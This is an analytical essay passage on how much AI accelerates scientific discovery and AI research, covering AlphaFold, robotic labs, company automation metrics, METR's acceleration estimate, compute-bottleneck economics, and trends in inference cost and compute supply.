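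Structural biologists still need experiments to check AlphaFold's predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with experimental measurements and found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts predicted with the highest confidence. They recommend treating predictions as hypotheses. Researchers can also learn little from a single predicted shape about how a protein moves, or what happens to a patient when a drug blocks it.

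Agrawal and colleagues classify AlphaFold as a strong design aid, and Benjamin Jones uses it as an example of a huge gain on a narrow task that does little for the wider problem of drug discovery. The table of stages supports his argument, because even predicting a protein's shape instantly affects only the early stages. His argument is weaker for later tools that build on AlphaFold's success. The programs Claude used to design binders were trained on the same archive as AlphaFold, and they reduced the amount of testing as well as the time spent on analysis.

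AlphaFold therefore supports Amodei's reply in areas where biologists already have a large, reliable and consistent collection of measurements. There is no archive of 170,000 drugs with a clear record of why each one did or didn't help patients, and building one would require the trials that the predictions are supposed to replace.

### Laboratories run by robots

If experiments limit biology, one response is to run more of them. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to design the next. The best recipe cost 40% less than the previous record.

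No human team would mix 36,000 recipes by hand. But the problem suited robots unusually well, because each reaction is small, finishes within hours and gives a single number as its result. The improvement was for one protein, and people still had to handle reagents and adjust the procedures.

Automation can also shift the difficulty to checking results, and running experiments day and night helps little if the products can't be identified reliably. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Chemists who examined the data argued that it had made no new materials, and they attributed the mistaken claims mainly to errors in the software's analysis of X-ray measurements.

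Some laboratory delays have nothing to do with experiments. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw measurements from a routine check of a chemical's identity and purity. The model returned its analysis in 23 minutes, and its figures closely matched the laboratory's. The laboratory's finished report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although for one of the two types of measurement, the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work each time. Most of the four days was probably spent waiting for someone to be free, and AI can remove that kind of delay without robots.

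Anthropic's laboratory is not automated. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

More robots let a laboratory run more experiments in each round, but they don't shorten the round. If cells take a week to respond and each round depends on the results of the last, the laboratory can complete at most 52 rounds a year. If each round is a three-month animal study, it can complete only four. The extra experiments in a round help only if they test something the others don't. In computer chess, running more tests at once brought sharply diminishing returns, but nobody has a similar estimate for biology.

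## AI companies: using AI to improve AI

At an AI company, research improves the system that does the research. If an engineer finds a more efficient way to train models, the company can train a more capable agent with the same compute, and that agent can help find the next improvement. Many steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, but this was a weaker loop because the extra coal did not improve the engines.

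Agents and experiments also compete for the same chips. An hour of chip time used for an agent's reasoning can't be used for the training run that would test the agent's idea. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this figure, think agents probably still account for a small share of research spending compared with salaries and experiments.

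### What the companies measure

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which collects them itself. Every row of this table except the last comes from Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 1× (2024) | 8× (second quarter of 2026) |
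| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speedup on a fixed training-code task | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April 2026) |
| Claude's next step judged better than a researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The share of merged code counts lines that reach production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Lines of code are a poor unit of research output, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined such a rise with a simple model in which staff used to spend half their time coding and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects and the amount of code.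 If the model is right, much of an eightfold rise must be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

In the training-code task, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the NanoGPT program, which dozens of people had already tuned, by only about 1.5%.

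The comparison of next steps is closer to a test of research judgment, but its design favors the model. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour, and another copy of Claude rated whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

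The last row comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a person in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or above in August, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

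Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this across companies and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% that Claude leads no longer took any staff time and nothing else changed, staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74).

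OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement relied on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), also tracks how agent use compares with labor costs, which is more relevant to the comparison with coal than lines of code are.

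### Is progress twice as fast?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Polls like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

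Even a real fourfold gain for staff need not make the company's models improve much faster. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

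METR published its own investigation on 5 November. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR's main conclusion, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

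The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the factor to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

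The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by assisting researchers, who still control the process. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have raised it to about 1.8.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of the conclusions but defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's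 companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The remaining disagreement is about how much faster staff must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that everyone would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times would be enough. It also cites a forecasting model that gives about eight. If labor is multiplied by n and the pace doubles, the elasticity of pace to labor is ln 2 ÷ ln n, which gives:

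- 0.19 if doubling takes 40 times the labor
- 0.33 if it takes eight times
- 0.43 if it takes five times

METR found that staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that rating is accurate and AI raised the pace of progress 1.8-fold, the elasticity of progress with respect to labor would be 0.24. If productivity actually rose only fourfold, the elasticity would be 0.42. Both figures are imprecise, partly because staff rated the newest model while the estimate of progress covers a whole year. But both are far below 1, which means that much of the extra labor did not become extra progress.

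### The compute-bottleneck argument

An AI company with unlimited agents would still have to test the agents' ideas, and it could run only so many tests on a fixed number of chips. It could learn more from each test by planning better, but people who expect chips to be a bottleneck think these gains will run out. Ideas also become harder to find, so progress would then require both better tests and more of them each year.

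Economists express this with a constant-elasticity formula, a more general form of the one used for human review of AI-written code:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labor from people and agents, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ describes how well labor and compute can replace each other. They are perfect substitutes when ρ = 1, and each limits what the other can achieve when ρ is below zero.

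With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, the effect of unlimited AI labor follows in three steps:

1. Set today's K and L to 1, which makes today's pace 1.
2. Keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero.
3. The pace then approaches 0.5^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−5) = 32.

So with compute fixed, even infinitely many perfect researchers could make progress only 32 times as fast as today. Other values of ρ give very different ceilings:

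| ρ | Pace with 4× labor | With 12× | With 100× | With unlimited labor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With four times the labor, the value of ρ has little effect on progress, so a company whose progress had nearly doubled could not tell from that alone whether it was close to a ceiling or had none. METR reports that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. That finding is stronger evidence than the doubling, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

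Epoch AI has used Oberfield and Raval's study of labor and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, AI progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today without more compute. Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, α, and equals α^(1/ρ). If that weight is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI's research inputs, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8. Sharing chips between agents and experiments raises the ceiling somewhat, because as agents become more efficient, a company can get the same work from fewer chips and give the rest to experiments. If agents used half the chips at the start, this could eventually double the compute for experiments, K, and raise the ceiling from 32 to 64. If they used a tenth, both would rise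 by only about 11%.

### Why one dataset gives two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relation between labor and compute directly. Their data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labor can replace compute without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

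The method relies on the price of compute, which has fallen sharply relative to researchers' pay. A company that minimizes its costs should therefore buy more compute per researcher. If compute's share of the budget rises as a result, the two are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found this in their baseline version, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The compute used in such an experiment has grown faster than the price of compute has fallen, so each experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, so they must find experiments hard to replace with labor. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of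 zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because they count different things. A given budget buys far more arithmetic than it did in 2014, but fewer experiments near the size of the largest model. The spending data alone can't establish whether researchers need the arithmetic or the large experiments. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline. But they point out that adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the baseline were right.

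The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year suggests a very different ratio, though it may define research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time, which could make both estimates badly wrong. The staff counts include people who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and similar sources.

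If σ is above 1, full automation leads to explosive progress when the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1, as in the calculation for chips and software. If σ is below 1, full automation leads to explosive progress only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused explosive progress.

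### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed reply to the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He objects to using estimates of ρ from studies of the rest of the economy. In those studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labor by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Longer-run studies find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around an abundant input, something fast agents might do for AI research in weeks.

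Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. Unlimited brilliant researchers could optimize every part of the software, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones, so he finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. But he gets this range by working backward from his judgment about the maximum pace, so anyone who thinks a limit of five is realistic has no reason to accept it. He says that position is worth exploring.

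In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine a company with as much total compute as a real one but fewer researchers and far less time to use it. Most people would expect it to make much less progress. They argue that if losing labor would slow research so much, then adding much more labor that also works faster should speed it up.

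Under the constant-elasticity formula, someone could accept the premise and reject the conclusion. With equal weights and ρ = −1, cutting labor to a fiftieth reduces the pace to about 4% of today's, but multiplying it by fifty raises the pace only 1.96 times. Today's companies would have to be near the point where labor stops being scarce. That could be true, because companies choose how many researchers to hire and how many chips to buy, and would avoid paying for much more of one than the other could keep busy. The thought experiment is a stronger argument against the view that researchers already matter little.

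Davidson's most important objection to the bottleneck argument is that research needs experiments, not compute as such. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. The number of experiments, which is fixed in the bottleneck argument, would then grow as the software improves.

Better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments a company can run if the useful ones are those near the size of the largest model. They make small and large runs more efficient by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that this number has fallen sharply over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. That is good evidence that a shortage of these experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but companies also added many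 researchers and trained much larger models in those years, and either could have made up for the lost experiments.

There is some evidence that small experiments are imperfect substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Some improvements therefore pay off only in large models, and researchers who test them in small ones may wrongly discard them. In an extreme version of this idea, a model's capability is:

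C = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 1, raising A to 100 doesn't increase capability until T grows too. When T reaches 10, capability is 100. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers kept building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed size.

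One Anthropic project illustrates the problem of scale. The company asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had recovered about 23% of the possible improvement in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defines a software explosion as software improvements that make training compute at least 100,000 times as effective in under a year, with no new hardware. Even with ρ at −0.2, he expects compute to become a serious bottleneck only late in the process, once cognitive labor has grown about 100,000-fold. In Davidson and colleagues' model of the whole economy, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth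 if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for ρ. They ask how much a small improvement in today's software speeds up the search for the next one, which includes whatever bottlenecks exist now. For acceleration to sustain itself, r times their two other elasticities must exceed 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

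By sustaining itself, they mean that software progress keeps speeding up even if the number of people and the amount of compute stay fixed. Their rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
2. Past models suggest that each 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as e raised to the index score, which makes this an elasticity of 6.5.
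3. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point raises research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had little clear effect on productivity. If staff became four times as productive over that range, each point added about 9% (ln 4 ÷ 16).

The product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, so the loop does not sustain itself. The true product for this period may be lower, because the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate and research effort includes experiments as well as labor.

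With a product of 0.56, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.56%, then another 0.31%, and so on, until the total reaches about 2.3%, more than twice the original improvement. METR's finding of twofold progress is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips.

This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates, however. Using the estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, instead of threefold, raises the product to about 1.2, above the threshold. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold since companies began running large numbers of agents, which would lower the product again. In a separate note published by METR, two of the nine researchers behind the paper call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

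The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain for the best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scores less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, the gain per point between the two would be above 15%. Both gains are informal self-reports, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly the answer could change than of what it is now.

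A different method gives a lower estimate. An older study implies that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the model. If a company spends its budget efficiently, running 1% more copies raises its research effort by 1% multiplied by the copies' share of research spending. Even at 35%, agents would have to account for about half of research spending for one point to add 15% to research effort. At 16%, one point could never add that much. These estimates date from 2023, before companies used agents widely.

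Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a self-sustaining loop could stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and agents can improve only one. Making that process 52 times as efficient, as Mythos Preview did with its practice program, makes the whole only 1.96 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can bring the total above 2. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind if agents are much better at tuning code than at designing new kinds of model. Agents might also become excellent at AI research without becoming equally good at other work, such as biology. METR's estimate of twofold progress doesn't rule out this possibility, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

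Companies could cheaply reduce the uncertainty by asking research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, labor and compute are strong complements. A better test would be to assign teams random amounts of each. This would be expensive with people, but could be less expensive with AI agents.

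## The cost and supply of computation

Diminishing returns would matter less if computation became cheap enough. At an elasticity of 0.3, roughly what the Erdős problems suggest, producing ten times the output takes about 2,150 times the compute (10^(1/0.3)). A laboratory on a fixed budget could still achieve that increase if prices fell fast enough and there were enough chips to rent.

The real cost of a horsepower of steam in Britain took 40 years to halve, from 1870 to 1910. How quickly AI is becoming cheaper depends on what is being priced. The price of achieving a given score on a test nearly halves every three months, but the price of a finished task may not be falling at all. The price of a token changes at a different rate from either.

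### Tokens, test scores and finished tasks

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices, most from archived web pages. Companies rarely cut the price of a model after launching it. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a given model fell by only 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. But the models on sale were getting better. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one scale of capability and estimated what a token from an equally capable model would have cost each month. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

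Half of this decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Leaving out six benchmarks that newer models may have seen in training lowers the estimated decline to 29% a year, and the interval then includes zero.

Prices per token probably fell faster in earlier years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that they fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

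The price per token doesn't show how many tokens a model needs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the two to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The evidence is strongest for science and mathematics questions. For software engineering, they had so few models that the uncertainty interval includes a rise in cost.

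Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report an even faster fall in price of 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. They track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a given score at each date. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached a score of 75% on a set of difficult science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents a question. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the same report gives a yearly fall of 1.84-fold for DNA sequencing and 1.51-fold for computing hardware.

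By this measure, AI gets cheaper by about as much in one quarter as steam power did in 40 years. But a benchmark score, unlike a horsepower, isn't a fixed amount of useful work. Companies may train models to do well on the benchmark, and few customers switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears. The price of reaching a given score also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Posted prices can also be far below costs if companies are selling at a loss to win customers.

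Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On science questions, scores rose only about half as fast when the researchers held cost fixed.

The price per token can fall while the price per task rises. Suppose tokens cost $10 per million and a model uses 10,000 of them on a task, so the task costs 10 cents. A year later tokens cost $1 per million, but a newer model uses a million of them on the same task, which now costs $1. The buyer may still be better off if the newer model succeeds more often.

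It is unclear whether finished tasks are getting cheaper in practice. Zhu estimates that the cost of a task at constant quality rose 36% a year starting from April 2025, rose 120% starting from September 2025, and fell 38% starting from March 2026. The sign depends on the window and the method, and every interval includes zero. The data are also thin, since Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The first version of the paper, from August, reported a per-task result that Zhu has since withdrawn.

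The last column of this table shows how long it would take for a fixed budget to buy 2,150 times as much if each trend continued.

| What the buyer pays for | Source | Yearly change in price | Years to 2,150 times as much |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A token from one particular model | Zhu | −7% | 110 |
| A token at equal capability | Zhu | −40% | 15 |
| A given benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times cheaper | 3 to 5 |
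| A given benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | 13 times cheaper | 3 |
| The best score so far | Gundlach and colleagues | 3 to 18 times dearer | Never |
| A finished task | Zhu | Unclear | Unclear |

These figures extrapolate from two or three years of data, so the differences between rows are more informative than the numbers. Which row applies to research depends on the problem. A biologist who wants thousands of datasets analyzed at a level models have already reached should benefit from the fast price declines. A mathematician with an open problem may need to run the best available model for a long time, and would then pay frontier prices.

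### What an hour of agent work costs

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had been growing exponentially, and in December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the cost of those tasks was growing too. He calculated hourly costs from a chart of performance against spending that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The hours are those a person would need, so an agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour on the same chart.

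Every model had a cheapest point, beyond which longer tasks cost more per hour.

| Model | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost nearer its limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 for 90-minute tasks |

For GPT-5, the total cost rises from about $10 for a 45-minute task to $240 for a two-hour one. Spending rises almost 25-fold while task length rises 2.7-fold, so the elasticity of task length with respect to spending is about 0.3. The cost of human labor rises roughly in proportion to task length, with an eight-hour task costing about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Ord concluded that part of the growth in time horizons came from spending that could not continue, and that affordable uses would fall increasingly behind the headline trend.

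He cautioned that the prices for OpenAI's models looked oddly high and seemed to be estimates, so the real costs could be several times lower. METR also runs each model until it stops improving, without trying to save money.

A reply on Redwood Research's blog puts the cost of AI work at the 50% horizon at about 3% of the human cost, which would be $3.60 an hour at Ord's wage of $120. The reply compares AI and human costs at that horizon, while Ord's main point is about how fast a model's hourly cost rises as it approaches its limit. Both can be right, because on Ord's figures Grok 4's hourly cost rose more than thirtyfold and was still only 11% of the human rate. The two do conflict over o3, which Ord put at almost three times the human rate, but that is one of the models whose prices he doubted.

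Neither figure includes the cost of failure, and at the 50% horizon half of the attempts fail. Suppose the agent costs 3% of what a person would, checking its work costs another 10%, and a person then does the half that failed. The total is 3 + 10 + 50 = 63% of the human cost, a saving of 37%. Making the agent free would raise the saving only to 40%.

Falling prices could make Ord's problem temporary. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarizes an answer by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who accepts much of Ord's reasoning but thinks Ord underestimates how fast costs fall. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. That is a good reason to expect today's most expensive results to become routine, but it doesn't make the next, more advanced results cheap. It also assumes that costs for agent work fall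 as they have on the benchmarks, which we can't confirm from Zhu's data.

### How much computation there is

The supply of computation can limit its use even when the price is low. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Together, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones, and only 500 million for the very long ones that agents often need.

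Memory explains most of the difference. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of everything in the request so far. A batch of users can share one reading of the parameters, but each user needs a separate record, which grows with the request. In long sessions, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle much of the time while data arrives. Engineers can reduce this delay, for example by having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large one check them all at once.

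These totals are large compared with what any single research project uses. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run averaged about 410,000 output tokens a second. On Epoch AI's figures, the chips behind these totals could support between 1,200 and 49,000 such runs at once. The true number is lower if OpenAI's unreleased model is much bigger than Kimi K2.6, which seems likely. Still, research on this scale is not yet close to using up the world's chips. It has to compete for them with all other uses of AI, just as agents and experiments compete for chips inside an AI company.

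That competition is intensifying. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. As with coal in Jevons's time, cheaper use has come with much more use. Epoch AI puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Taking the capacity for medium-length requests, the time until demand catches up is:

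time = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

The estimate is under five months at the top of the demand range and about three years at the bottom. Higher prices would presumably slow demand before then, and many customers would switch to smaller models. The estimate also leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power, and Epoch AI considers its demand figures highly uncertain.

According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, developers have been saying that usage limits and the blocking of outside tools already look like signs of a computing shortage. The Purdue agents had the same problem on a small scale, spending most of their time waiting for usage limits to reset.

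### Chips, power and money

Memory and advanced chips currently limit the supply of computation. Epoch AI estimates that total memory speed is growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than arithmetic capacity, so the memory limit should ease. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were asking for more. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, so much of that money will not produce chips until later in the decade.

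Getting a data center connected to electricity is a bigger problem than paying for the power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion and its operating cost, including electricity, at $0.9 billion a year. Ten years of operation would cost less than a quarter of the up-front cost, so free power would make computation only a little cheaper. But one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and new power stations, transmission lines and transformers can take years. Waiting for power already delays individual sites, though companies can avoid some of the wait by building where power is available or generating their own.

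Physics sets a much more distant limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips drawing about 120 kilowatts uses roughly 60 million times that for each four-bit operation, although one operation erases more than one bit. The bound also does not cap the research that a joule can support, because nobody knows a minimum number of erased bits per discovery and computers can in principle avoid some erasures.

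Financing will probably become the main limit on the growth of computation after chip supply but before physical limits. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, a growth rate of about 1.6-fold a year.

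A rough calculation suggests that computing capacity can't keep growing 3.4-fold a year unless spending speeds up:

1. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30% a year, so each dollar buys 1.43 times as much (1 ÷ 0.7).
2. With spending growing 1.6-fold, the amount bought each year grows about 2.3-fold (1.6 × 1.43).
3. If both rates hold, the total stock of computing capacity must eventually grow at the same 2.3-fold rate.

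Capacity has grown faster than this partly because AI's share of the cloud companies' spending has risen, and that share can't pass 100%. Other buyers could fill some of the gap, and chips could improve faster than they have. Over five years, capacity would multiply about 450 times at 3.4-fold a year and about 64 times at 2.3-fold. If spending stopped growing, the long-run rate would be only 1.43-fold a year, which would multiply capacity about six times in five years.

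At an elasticity of 0.3, those three paths would multiply research output by about 6.3, 3.5 and 1.7. Output differs much less between the paths than compute does, because when returns are low, losing compute also reduces output less. The calculation holds the AI model fixed, so it omits the output lost because slower growth in compute would probably also delay better models.
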